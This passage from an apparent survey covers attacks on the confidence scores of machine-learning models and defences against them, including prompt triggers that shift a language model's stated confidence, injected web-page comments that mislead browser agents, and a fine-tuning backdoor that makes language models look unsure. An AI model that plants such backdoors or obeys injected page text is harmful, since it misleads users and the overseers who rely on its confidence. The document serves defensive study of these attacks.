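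The experiments covered medical exam questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions that need several reasoning steps. The table gives averages over these datasets and four ways of asking for confidence. The first row combines Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5.

| Attack | Model | Drop in stated confidence (points) | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
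| Synonyms | Both | 5.8 | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Random word edits | Llama-3-70B | 4.7 | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| Random word edits | GPT-4o | 4.8 | 13.3% | 32.5% |
| Random trigger words | Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 45.2% | 62.0% |
| Optimised trigger words | Llama-3-8B | 10.3 | 55.9% | 62.4% |
| Natural-sounding trigger | Llama-3-8B | 3.4 | 7.2% | 22.3% |
| Random trigger words | GPT-3.5 | 0.8 | 5.9% | 20.6% |
| Optimised trigger words | GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 6.9% | 26.2% |
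| Natural-sounding trigger | GPT-3.5 | 6.7 | 6.5% | 25.9% |

None of these is a calibration attack in the strict sense, because every one changed some answers. On Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 together, random word edits changed 42.0% of correct answers and 74.0% of wrong ones, while stated confidence fell by only 7.6 points. (These rates do not translate directly into lost accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer makes it right.)

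Much of this instability does not come from the search for low confidence, since a trigger of random words changed 45.2% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers but left its average confidence almost the same. The natural-sounding trigger on GPT-3.5 came closest to a calibration attack. It changed about as many correct answers as random words did but lowered confidence by 6.7 points, compared with 0.8 for random words, so changed answers probably don't explain most of the drop.

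Obadinma and Zhu found the largest confidence changes on questions where the answer also changed. But they also tried versions that focused on confidence alone, and report that vulnerability did not depend strongly on whether the answer changed. An attacker could make any of the question attacks strict by discarding every edit that changes the answer, though this would take more queries. A fixed trigger is harder to constrain because it has to preserve the answers to questions the attacker has not seen.

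The averages are small partly because a model's stated confidence depends only weakly on the question. When Obadinma and Zhu removed words in order of importance, answers changed increasingly often, but average confidence moved by less than 15 points even with most of the question gone. By contrast, adding phrases that asked the model to change its confidence produced very large shifts. Obadinma and Zhu only tried to lower confidence, and they expect that attacks to raise it can shift it less because the models already report high values.

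Few later studies test stated confidence while holding the answer fixed. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also examined this, but left it out of their main results. They cite a 2025 study in which changes to prompts made uncertainty estimates worse at ranking answers, and a 2024 study that planted a backdoor during training, a type of attack covered in the next section.

### When injected text changes the decision too

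Text that an attacker plants on a web page can ruin both accuracy and calibration. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Too Fast to Doubt?* on four models that choose an action and return a probability without writing out their reasoning. In each of 1,440 artificial browser tasks, the model had to use numbers on the page to click the correct button. The attacker could edit only a comment, which either stated a false result or gave the numbers a false meaning. For example, if A is 2 and B is 3, the comment might claim that these values mean −2 and −3, so that A appears larger.

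Average accuracy was 91.0% on clean pages. In 81.2% of tasks, at least one of the two comments made the model choose the attacker's button. Average ECE rose from 0.026 to 0.367 with false results and 0.361 with false meanings. At 91% accuracy, an overconfidence attack that didn't change the model's decisions could raise ECE to at most 0.09. Most of the increase must therefore come from the models making wrong decisions while remaining highly confident, unless they had become badly underconfident, which does not fit the errors that followed.

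Among tasks that the model had solved on the clean page, wrong decisions with a confidence of at least 0.8 outnumbered wrong decisions with lower confidence in six of the eight combinations of model and comment type. Raising the confidence threshold did not reliably remove the errors, and sometimes increased the error rate among accepted decisions. A calibration attack causes the same practical harm, but here accuracy also collapses, which an operator would see by checking even a small sample of decisions against the true answers.

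## Attacks on calibration during training

The attacks described so far modify the inputs to a trained model. An attacker who can influence training changes the model itself, so its confidence can be wrong even on unmodified inputs. The attacker doesn't have to access each input or query the model with it.

An attacker who interferes with training gives up control over individual labels. A test-time attacker can compare an altered input's label with the original one and shrink the perturbation if they differ. During training there is no original prediction to compare with, and even retraining without an attack changes some of a model's labels. The studies below therefore mostly check that accuracy stays the same, which is a looser requirement than keeping every label the same.

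### A malicious participant in federated learning

In federated learning, many parties, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some clients. They train it for a few steps on their own data and send back their updates, which the server combines. The standard rule, FedAvg, averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data.

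In *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who controls how some of the clients train but cannot interfere with the server or the honest clients. In the main experiments, 13 of the 50 clients were malicious, and the server picked five clients at random in each of 100 rounds.

During training, the malicious clients divide the logits by a temperature τ before applying softmax, and minimise

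$$\ell_\tau = -\log \frac{e^{r_y/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

where y is the true class. Nobody divides by τ once the model is in use. Suppose training pushes the model towards 84% confidence in "cat", which ordinarily takes logits of 4, 2 and 1. With τ = 2, the logits have to reach 8, 4 and 2 to give 84%, and in use they give 98%. With τ = 0.5, logits of 2, 1 and 0.5 are enough, and in use they give 63%. High temperatures therefore cause overconfidence and low ones underconfidence, while "cat" keeps the largest logit throughout.

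The temperature also changes the size of each training step, because the gradient of this loss with respect to logit k is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\big(p_{k,\tau} - \mathbb{1}[k = y]\big)$$

where $p_{k,\tau}$ is the probability computed with the temperature. A malicious client multiplies its learning rate by τ to cancel the factor in front. Its updates then look much like honest ones. After ten local steps on CIFAR-10, they had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with an honest update (1 means the same direction). Training on wrong labels gave at most 0.31.

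Lee and colleagues also give a proof that training converges much as it would without the attack, but it treats the malicious step as approximately equal to the honest one. If the two were exactly equal, the attack could not change the model's confidence at all, so the proof leaves out the difference that makes the attack work. The evidence that accuracy survives therefore comes from the experiments. Each cell below gives accuracy, then ECE, with FedAvg.

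| Dataset | No attack | Overconfidence (τ = 5) | Underconfidence (τ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.6%, 0.031 | 91.1%, 0.050 | 91.4%, 0.053 |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.6%, 0.016 | 67.6%, 0.135 | 68.3%, 0.077 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.2%, 0.156 | 37.6%, 0.382 | 35.4%, 0.116 |

The attack had its largest effect on a network that was wrong more than 60% of the time. Overconfidence cannot exceed the error rate, so the attack could increase overconfidence far more on CIFAR-100 than on MNIST, where the limit was about 0.09.

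On CIFAR-100, the underconfidence attack improved calibration, because the honest model was already overconfident. Similarly, a mild overconfidence attack on MNIST (τ = 2) cut ECE from 0.031 to 0.009. To worsen calibration, an attacker needs to know whether the honest model is overconfident or underconfident, or has to attack strongly enough to overshoot. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy began to fall noticeably above a temperature of about 10.

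Servers can replace FedAvg with rules designed to filter out malicious updates. Lee and colleagues tested three such rules and plotted the results without giving exact ECE values.

| Rule | Treatment of updates | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Averages them all | Almost unchanged | Shifts in the direction the attacker chose |
| FLTrust | Favours updates that agree with one the server computes on trusted data | Much higher than with the next two rules | Still strongly underconfident at low τ; overconfidence at high τ reduced but not removed |
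| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other | Below about 50% | Shifts in the same direction as with FedAvg |
| MultiKrum | Keeps the updates closest to the others | Below about 50% | Shifts in the same direction as with FedAvg |

FLTrust judges an update mainly by its direction, and the malicious updates point almost the same way as honest ones. FoolsGold and MultiKrum probably lost accuracy because they also discarded useful updates from honest clients, whose data differed. An operator would notice that loss but would have reason to blame the filter rather than the attack.

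In a test on heartbeat recordings, a system sent every prediction with a confidence below 0.9 to a clinician. The underconfidence attack raised the number of correct predictions sent for review from 1,647 to 8,465, and the overconfidence attack raised the number of unreviewed errors from 250 to 1,812. These errors include wrong predictions of every kind, although Lee and colleagues describe them in their abstract as missed critical cases.

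Recalibration should undo much of this attack, because the attack shifts confidences but is not designed to reverse their order. Lee and colleagues tried four recalibration methods. Temperature scaling worked best, but it did not consistently restore the original calibration. It also needs labelled data that represent all the clients, which a federated server rarely has.

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

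An attacker who doesn't control the training procedure may still be able to contribute training data. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning*, target a single out-of-domain input, meaning one unlike the data the model was built for. A good uncertainty method would give this input low confidence and reject it, but the poisoned training data create a false region of high confidence around the input, so the model accepts it.

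The poisoned examples all have correct labels, so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. Earlier clean-label attacks slightly altered training images so that the network's internal representation of them resembled that of the target. Zeng and colleagues tested their attack on standard image datasets and on the detection of COVID-19 misinformation. They conclude that leading uncertainty methods can be extremely vulnerable, while the model's overall performance does not suffer.

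The label constraint matters little for inputs that belong to none of the known classes, because every label is wrong and low confidence is the only protection.

Deleting training data can affect calibration, as adding data can. Privacy laws give people a right to have their data removed, and model owners may use "unlearning" methods to remove its influence without retraining from scratch. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) presents what it calls the first study of malicious unlearning requests that change a model's uncertainty while preserving its predicted labels.

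### A trigger that makes a language model unsure

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when an input contains a trigger. In *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024), Zeng, Jin and colleagues planted one that makes a language model look unsure about multiple-choice questions without changing its answers.

The attacker records a trained model's answers to 2,000 questions, adds the trigger to half of the fine-tuning examples, and trains the model on two losses. The first is the KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's probabilities on questions with the trigger. The second is the cross-entropy with the recorded answers, which is meant to keep the model's answers the same. If the second loss also covers questions with the trigger, the combined loss has the same minimum as the loss Cheng and colleagues used on images. At that minimum, with six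 options and a weight of 5 on the first loss, the recorded answer would have a probability of 31% and each of the others 14%.

Zeng and colleagues tried three triggers: a short string before the word "Answer:", a change from "Answer:" to "The answer is", and a Shakespearean rewrite of the prompt text before the question. The second would be hard to spot, since an innocent user could type it. The table gives success rates for the short string.

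| Model | New questions of a similar kind | Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 76.8% |
| Yi-34B | 97.2% | 100% |

On medical exam questions with four options instead of six, the rate fell to 57.2% for Mistral but stayed high for the other three models.

These rates do not measure the size of the damage, because any increase in uncertainty counts as a success, however small. Zeng and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy and by the number of answers in a conformal prediction set, and reported the lower of the two success rates. A trigger with no systematic effect would "succeed" on about half of all questions if entropy were the only measure. A rate of 100% rules out such a trigger, but the confidence a user sees could have fallen from 90% to 80% or to 20%.

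The backdoor was hard to remove from Mistral, the only model on which defences were tested. Training the model on another 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%. Clean questions do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it. Deleting suspicious words from the prompt lowered the rate to 98%, and removing the 20% of parameters closest to zero lowered it to 76.8%.

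### An owner who fakes uncertainty

A model's owner may also want its confidence to be wrong. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants but would attract regulators' attention if it rejected them. Instead, the lender trains its model to give low-confidence predictions for these applicants, then sends them through a review so slow and demanding that many give up.

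Their attack, Mirage, trains the model normally on everyone else. For the targeted group, it pushes the model's probabilities towards

$$t_y = \varepsilon + \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{K}, \qquad t_j = \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{K} \ \text{ for every other class}$$

so the true class y leads every other class by ε. In a two-class loan model with ε = 0.2, the targets are 60% and 40%.

| Task | Targeted group (share of data) | Accuracy on the group, before / after | ECE on all data, before / after | Gap in the targeted bin |
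|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 in 20 broad classes | Willow trees (1.0%) | 92.0% / 92.2% | 0.066 / 0.182 | 0.58 |
| Age from a photograph | White male faces (22.9%) | 61.7% / 61.8% | 0.067 / 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want a home improvement loan (2.2%) | 93.6% / 93.7% | 0.009 / 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs (8.4%) | 76.3% / 76.3% | 0.011 / 0.023 | 0.09 |

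Accuracy on all the data changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every case. ECE at least doubled, but the willow figures give reason to doubt that an auditor could easily catch the attack this way. Changing the confidence of 1% of predictions can raise ECE by at most 0.02, and lowering their confidence to the target of 19% should raise ECE by only about 0.007. ECE rose by 0.116, so most of the increase must have come from other images. Rabanser and colleagues had recalibrated the model before the attack, and the further training probably undid some of that recalibration. An owner who recalibrated again afterwards could probably avoid much of the increase.

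Their audit therefore checks each bin separately. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which the owner can prove a statement about the model without revealing the model. The audit works as follows:

1. The auditor supplies labelled reference data, preferably examples that the owner has not seen.
2. The owner commits to a model, which fixes its parameters without disclosing them.
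3. The owner proves that the committed model produced the probabilities for each reference example.
4. The protocol sorts the predictions into bins and checks whether the gap between accuracy and confidence in every bin is below a public limit.
5. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

Rabanser and colleagues prove that a model's owner can add neurons that detect a chosen region of inputs and change the logits only there. A proof that the model ran correctly is not enough to catch this, because the false uncertainty is part of the model's parameters.

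Larger models require much more time and communication. Each reference example took 0.42 seconds for the loan model, but an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication for the age model. An audit with 1,000 faces would take almost four days on the laptop used for testing.

The audit can also detect miscalibration only in groups that the reference data cover. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted group from the reference data, the attack became harder to detect. The attack is also easier to hide in a two-class model, because confidence never falls below 50% and many untargeted predictions may fall in the same bin as the targeted ones. For the income model, the gap should be about 0.21 for the targeted group alone, but it was only 0.09 for the whole bin. Checking calibration separately for each group of applicants would avoid this dilution if the auditor knew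 which groups to check. Because models can also become miscalibrated by accident, a failed audit justifies an investigation but does not prove bad intent.

### What each attacker needs and what clean data reveal

| Attacker | Must control | Inputs affected | Check on clean data that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time attacker | Each input, plus access to the model or a substitute | Altered inputs | None, because the model is unchanged |
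| Federated client | Training on some of the clients | All inputs | Calibration on ordinary test data |
| Data poisoner | Some training examples | Inputs close to the target | Confidence on out-of-domain inputs, if they include some close to the target |
| Backdoor attacker | Fine-tuning | Inputs with the trigger | None without the trigger |
| Owner | All of the training | The chosen group | Calibration in each bin or group, if the data cover the group |

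Only the federated attack should show up reliably in a calibration test on ordinary data, and even then a single ECE value is not enough, because the mild attack on MNIST lowered ECE. The sign of the gap between accuracy and confidence is more informative. When Lee and colleagues tracked this gap from round to round on CIFAR-10, the attacked models moved steadily away from the honest one while their accuracy curves overlapped. Lee and colleagues had trained an honest model for comparison, but an operator has only one training run. They found that large differences between honest clients' data also shift calibration.

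## Detecting attacks and defending against them

Tests on clean data can't reveal a test-time attack, so the operator has to detect altered inputs as they arrive or build a system whose confidence scores are harder to manipulate.

### Three detectors

Galil and El-Yaniv expected calibration attacks to be harder to detect than ordinary attacks because their perturbations can be smaller. Obadinma and colleagues tested this with three published detectors on ResNet-50. Each detector measures some property of an image, then uses logistic regression to classify the image as attacked or clean.

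Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly an image acquires neighbours as the search radius grows. In a space of d dimensions, the number of points within distance r grows roughly as $r^d$. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances to the k nearest images in a batch, the usual estimate of d is

$$-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

The detector computes this at several layers of the network, where adversarial images tend to give different values from clean ones.

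The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian distribution to the network's features for each class. Given the features h of a new image, it computes the distance to the closest class,

$$\min_c\,(h - \mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average for class c and Σ is the covariance. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where clean images vary little. The third detector, SpectralDefense, takes the Fourier transform of the image, which splits it into patterns of different frequencies, and looks for unusual strengths among them.

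The table shows results on CIFAR-100. Each figure is an AUC, the percentage chance that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50.

| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, ordinary | 90.1 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Square Attack, underconfidence | 54.2 | 90.2 | 70.5 |
| Square Attack, overconfidence | 63.9 | 78.1 | 52.3 |
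| PGD, ordinary | 93.7 | 99.3 | 100 |
| PGD, underconfidence | 64.5 | 83.1 | 74.9 |
| PGD, overconfidence | 88.7 | 96.7 | 94.2 |

The PGD overconfidence attack remained easy to detect. On Caltech-101, LID detected it better (89.1) than ordinary PGD (84.8). On the GTSRB traffic signs, all three detectors scored at least 87 against every PGD calibration attack.

Perturbation size probably explains most of this pattern. The PGD overconfidence attack keeps 80% of its pixel changes at each step, while the underconfidence version keeps 5%. The Square Attack version of the overconfidence attack typically stopped after one query, so it could not have changed much more than one small patch.

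Part of the drop for the Square Attack may also come from a change unrelated to calibration. The ordinary version starts with vertical stripes, which leave a strong mark in the Fourier spectrum, and the calibration version omits them. A fairer comparison would leave the stripes out of both.

Even a detector with an AUC of 90 is of limited use when attacks are rare. The Mahalanobis detector classified 80.5% of images correctly in the underconfidence test on CIFAR-100. If attackers alter one image in a hundred, and the detector is equally accurate on clean and altered images, only about 4% of the images it flags will have been altered. Obadinma and colleagues tuned two of the detectors for each case and reported the best setting. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect will probably do worse.

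Visual explanations of the model's decisions didn't help either. Obadinma and colleagues used GradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. The highlighted regions hardly changed on Caltech-101 images where the attack had moved the model's confidence by at least ten points.

An operator could instead monitor the average confidence over many inputs, which requires no labels. On CIFAR-100, the underconfidence attack cut ResNet-50's average confidence from 91.6% to 46.5%, a drop large enough to notice without a specialized detector. This only works if the attacker alters a large share of the inputs. An attack on a few loan applications would barely move the average.

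### Why a temperature fitted on clean data fails

A good defence should reduce ECE and also restore higher confidence to correct predictions than to wrong ones. Obadinma and colleagues measured only ECE and the KS error, neither of which measures this ranking directly.

They ran the black-box maximum miscalibration attack against a range of defences. These are the results for ResNet-50.

| Defence | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Clean ECE, CIFAR-100 | Attacked ECE, CIFAR-100 | Attacked ECE, Caltech-101 | Attacked ECE, GTSRB |
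|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 |
| Multi-domain temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.068 | 0.617 | 0.319 | 0.468 |
| Splines | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.104 | 0.129 |
| AAA | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 |
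| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean CIFAR-100 images but made it slightly worse under attack. The network was initially overconfident, so the fitted temperature was presumably above 1, which lowers confidence. The attack also lowers confidence on most images, and the two effects add up.

Suppose an attacker has tied two classes at logits of 5, while the other 98 classes have logits of 0. The confidence is 38%, and dividing the logits by a temperature of 1.25 reduces it to 26%. Where the network was underconfident on clean data, as on Caltech-101, the correction raised confidence instead and helped a little.

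No single temperature could undo this attack, because it would have to raise confidence in correct predictions while lowering it in wrong ones. Multi-domain temperature scaling tries to choose a temperature for each image. Obadinma and colleagues found the best temperature separately for clean, underconfidence-attacked and overconfidence-attacked images, then trained a linear regression to predict the right temperature from an image's features. This brought little benefit, partly because the method depends on detecting the attack, and the regression often failed to identify which kind had taken place.

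The spline method was the worst defence on CIFAR-100 but among the better ones on the other two datasets. This may be because a recalibration function fitted to a network with 97% accuracy maps nearly every score to about 97%. ECE would then stay low for the same reason as in the constant-confidence example, but the scores would be little help in identifying wrong predictions.

Two training methods also failed. One penalises any gap between average confidence and accuracy within a training batch, and the other searches for parameters around which the loss is flat. Under attack, models trained with these methods had an ECE of 0.604 and 0.609 respectively on CIFAR-100, about the same as with no defence.

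### Compression scaling

Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling for accurate models, assuming that attacks do most of their harm by lowering confidence. The method squeezes the range of confidences into a narrow band near the top. They divided the range into 15 bins and used the top three or four as the band. For each image, the method finds the temperature that moves the model's confidence from its original bin to the corresponding place in the band.

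If the bins stay in order and the band is the top three, a confidence of p becomes

$$p_{\text{new}} = 0.8 + 0.2\,p$$

In the earlier example with eight correct predictions at 0.5 and two wrong ones at 1, the correct ones move to 0.9 and the wrong ones stay at 1. ECE falls from 0.60 to 0.28. AURC stays at 0.49, the worst possible value, because the two errors still have the highest confidence.

Obadinma and colleagues argue that much of the ranking of predictions by confidence should survive an attack, because raising confidence is slow and wrong predictions may not reach very high confidence. An operator could then still reject the lowest-ranked predictions. However, their results for the undefended CIFAR-100 network imply that the attack left wrong predictions with higher average confidence than correct ones. Under attack, the network had an accuracy of 88.1%, an average confidence of 50.2%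 and an ECE of 0.606. Because ECE cannot exceed the average gap between each prediction's confidence and its ideal value (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), the wrong predictions must have averaged at least 95% confidence and the correct ones at most 44%. Compression would not undo this reversal.

The experiment seems to have applied compression after the attack was over, so that the attacker never saw the compressed scores. The underconfidence part of the attack stops when the scores of the top two classes are within 0.01 of each other, which cannot happen if every prediction's confidence is above 0.7. Yet the attack finished after a median of 39 queries, about the same as without a defence.

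An attacker who knew about compression scaling could not raise ECE much further. With every confidence between 0.8 and 1, the maximum ECE for a model with 88% accuracy is 0.88 × 0.2 + 0.12, or about 0.30. But the defence also prevents the model from assigning a confidence below 0.8 to any input, attacked or not. A system that sends predictions with confidence below 0.7 to a person would therefore send none. For a model with 69% accuracy, the same band would produce an ECE of at least 0.11 on clean data.

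### Misleading the attacker's search

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) slightly alters the logits that the model returns, so that a black-box attacker who follows the scores searches in the wrong direction. It can do this by dividing the range of margins into short intervals and reversing the direction of change within each. For example, an attacker who lowers the true margin from 0.48 to 0.46 might see the reported margin rise from 0.42 to 0.44, and so discard the change. The label stays the same, and the reported confidence stays close to the true one.

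AAA worked well against random squares, with an attacked ECE of 0.225 on CIFAR-100 and 0.071 on GTSRB. The average number of queries on CIFAR-100 dropped from 72.9 to 7.7, while the median was still 31.5. If the average counts unfinished attacks as zero, as the earlier query figures suggest, most searches failed. In that case AAA may also have protected the order of the confidences, because it stopped the attacker from moving them, whereas compression scaling only adjusts them afterwards.

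AAA is unlikely to stop an attacker who knows about it. It leaves the network as vulnerable as before and only hides how each change to the input affects the scores. An attacker with the model's parameters can compute gradients from the original logits. An attacker without them can use Galil and El-Yaniv's transferred attack, which takes its direction from a substitute model and needs only labels from the target. AAA doesn't change the labels, so it doesn't mislead this attack. The attacker could also take larger steps that cross several intervals at once, because over that distance the reported scores do move in the same direction as the true ones.

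### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the network rather than its outputs. Each training step attacks the current images, then updates the network to classify the altered images correctly. Obadinma and colleagues trained ResNet-50 against ordinary label-changing PGD with 15 steps and a bound of 0.1. Their specialised version, calibration attack adversarial training, used the PGD versions of their underconfidence and overconfidence attacks, with ten steps and a bound of 0.05.

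The specialised version gave less protection on all three datasets in the table, and for the vision transformer on CIFAR-100 (0.537 against 0.519) and Caltech-101 (0.316 against 0.229). Its training attack was probably too weak, because it had half the perturbation bound and this form of PGD had done far less damage to an undefended CIFAR-100 network than the Square Attack used in the test.

Keeping the label fixed also reduces how much each image contributes to training. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. If an ordinary attack pushes that probability down to 1%, the loss is 4.6. An underconfidence attack that stops at a two-way tie gives a loss of 0.69, and an overconfidence attack on a correct prediction gives almost none. Half of the specialised training images therefore had very little effect on the network. This also explains why accuracy fell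 less with specialised training, to 84.2%, than with ordinary adversarial training, to 79.0%.

The result doesn't show that specialised training is a bad idea. Cheng and colleagues found that their inverse adversarial training, which uses correctly labelled images with low confidence, resisted their own underconfidence attack better than standard adversarial training did. A fair test would give both kinds of training the same bound and an attack that makes full use of it.

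Heavier adversarial training gave better results. Obadinma and colleagues used CIFAR-100 to attack three networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of models that resist label-changing attacks. ECE after the attack was between 0.209 and 0.248, even though the perturbation bound of 0.05 was larger than the ranking's 8/255 (about 0.031). But ECE was already between 0.137 and 0.190 on clean images, and two of the networks had accuracies of only 69.0% and 62.2%. Obadinma and colleagues consider these networks unsuitable wherever calibration matters.

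### Is ordinary adversarial training enough?

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* reaches a more favourable conclusion, that operators can rely on existing robust models and don't need a special defence. Its argument starts from a problem with two classes. Suppose that, for some input, class A is correct with probability z. Ordinary training settles on a predicted probability of α = z, which is perfect calibration. Now suppose that an attacker can always take β away from the probability of the true class. Adversarial training then minimises

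$$-z\log(\alpha - \beta) - (1 - z)\log(1 - \alpha - \beta)$$

and the minimum is at

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1)$$

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the model reports 0.74 instead of 0.9. Adversarial training therefore makes a model underconfident on clean data. The paper argues that this makes overconfidence attacks harder because they start from lower confidence. It also argues that resistance to label changes makes underconfidence attacks harder because those attacks move inputs towards the decision boundary.

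The algebra proves the underconfidence, but the argument that underconfidence leads to resistance is weaker. It takes β as given, so it can't show that adversarial training reduces β. An attack may also lower a prediction's confidence to 51% without changing its label. That prediction counts as robust in an accuracy test, even though a calibration attacker would consider the attack a success.

The experiments covered 15 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. The attacks used 150 steps of PGD, at bounds of 8/255 and 4/255, to make the entropy of each prediction as high or as low as possible. The paper's main measure is the uncertainty span, the average distance between these two extremes. Excluding one model with unreliable gradients, the spans ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10, or 15% to 40% of the maximum entropy. On ImageNet they were 20% to 33% of the maximum.

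A small entropy span can mean that the model is always unsure. If an attacker can move a two-class model's margin between 1 and 3, the span is 0.39. Dividing all the logits by 10 shrinks the span to 0.01, but it doesn't change how the model's predictions rank by confidence or how much the attacker can change that ranking.

This seems to have affected the ranking. Four of the CIFAR-10 models with the smallest spans, from 0.35 to 0.38, were underconfident by 27 to 32 percentage points on clean images. Four others, with spans from 0.56 to 0.82, were underconfident by only 9 to 11 points. A ResNet-18 with a span of 0.34 had the largest gap on clean images, at 39 points. Recalibrating these models before measuring the span would show how much of their apparent robustness remains.

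The calibration results are more reassuring. Excluding the model with unreliable gradients, the underconfidence attack moved the gap between accuracy and confidence by 5 to 18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8 to 14 points on ImageNet. However, the attacks didn't have to preserve labels, so if accuracy fell along with confidence, the gap would understate the fall in confidence. The tables also don't include an undefended model for comparison.

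On ImageNet, Emde and colleagues tested attacks that keep the label fixed. Their strongest attack raised calibration error by more than 40 points on an ordinary ResNet-50, but by less than five on an adversarially trained network. So adversarial training can protect calibration well at small perturbation bounds. The weaker results of Obadinma and colleagues come from a larger bound and from training that they deliberately kept light to preserve accuracy. Their attack also moved confidence in both directions at once, unlike the two one-way attacks in *On the Robustness*.

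*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* includes two tests of whether a model under attack remains less certain about unfamiliar images than familiar ones, as it should. Both mixed familiar CIFAR-10 images with unfamiliar images, then lowered the entropy of the model's predictions on the unfamiliar ones. When the unfamiliar images were MNIST digits, the probability of ranking a familiar and an unfamiliar image correctly fell by only 0.03 to 0.09 on the six models tested. When they came from CIFAR-100 classes that the models had not learned, it fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 on five of the models. On the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, worse than guessing, although that model was 93.7% accurate on clean images and 63.9% accurate under ordinary attack. A model that resists label changes can therefore still fail to rank images correctly by uncertainty. Neither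 test measures whether the model remains less certain about its wrong predictions than its correct ones on familiar inputs, which is the ranking that matters most for a calibration attack.

### Training against an uncertain attacker

Standard adversarial training prepares a model for one particular attack. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, instead describe the attacker by a probability distribution $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$ over altered inputs $x'$, where θ stands for the model's parameters. The model learns from the average over that distribution:

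$$p(y \mid x, \theta) = \int p(y \mid x', \theta)\, p(x' \mid x, \theta)\, dx'$$

One defence trains the model on randomly drawn attacked versions of each image. Some versions of this defence mix several kinds of attack, and another uses a second neural network to generate the attacks. Purification, a separate approach used after training, identifies which clean training images an attack could have turned into the observed image and averages the model's predictions for them.

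Arce and colleagues tested Bayesian neural networks on MNIST digits against an attack that raises entropy under an l2 bound of 2. They report negative log-likelihood (NLL), where lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy, clean / attacked | NLL, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96% / 89% | 0.12 / 0.41 |
| Standard adversarial training | 87% / 79% | 2.82 / 3.24 |
| Mixture of attacks | 97% / 94% | 0.22 / 0.43 |
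| Attacks from a neural network | 96% / 93% | 0.38 / 0.81 |
| Purification, updated for each input | 89% / 88% | 3.46 / 3.38 |

None of the defences had a lower NLL under this attack than the undefended network. The mixture's NLL was close to the undefended network's, and it kept more of its accuracy. Accuracy fell in every case because the attack could change labels. Against attacks that also aimed to cause errors, the mixture did far better than the undefended network.

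Standard adversarial training did badly with or without an attack. Its NLL was above 2.30, which is what a model would get by giving every digit a probability of 10%, so it must have been confidently wrong on some images, whereas the two-class theory predicts underconfidence. Its accuracy of 87% is also very low for MNIST, which suggests a poorly trained model more than a general flaw in the method. Purification was stable under attack, but its NLL was worse than that of uniform guessing throughout.

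Arce and colleagues also tested whether entropy could still filter out bad inputs. They combined images of digits and clothing, then attacked the digits to make them misclassified and uncertain, and the clothing to make it look familiar. When only the half of the images with the lowest entropy was kept, the mixture and the neural-network version had the highest accuracy at every attack strength. This is some evidence that this kind of training keeps the ranking of inputs by entropy useful, but the score drops both when more digits are misclassified and when the ranking gets worse. Attacking only the digits, without changing their predicted labels, would separate the two effects.

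## Guarantees on calibration under attack

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks have often broken defences that came without guarantees. Obadinma and colleagues did far more damage to an undefended CIFAR-100 network with random squares than with PGD, so testing with PGD alone would have badly underestimated the danger.

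A certificate is a proof that the calibration error cannot exceed a stated value under any perturbation within a given bound, including perturbations from attacks that nobody has invented yet. The true worst case lies between that value and the highest error that a known attack has produced within the same bound.

### Averaging over noise

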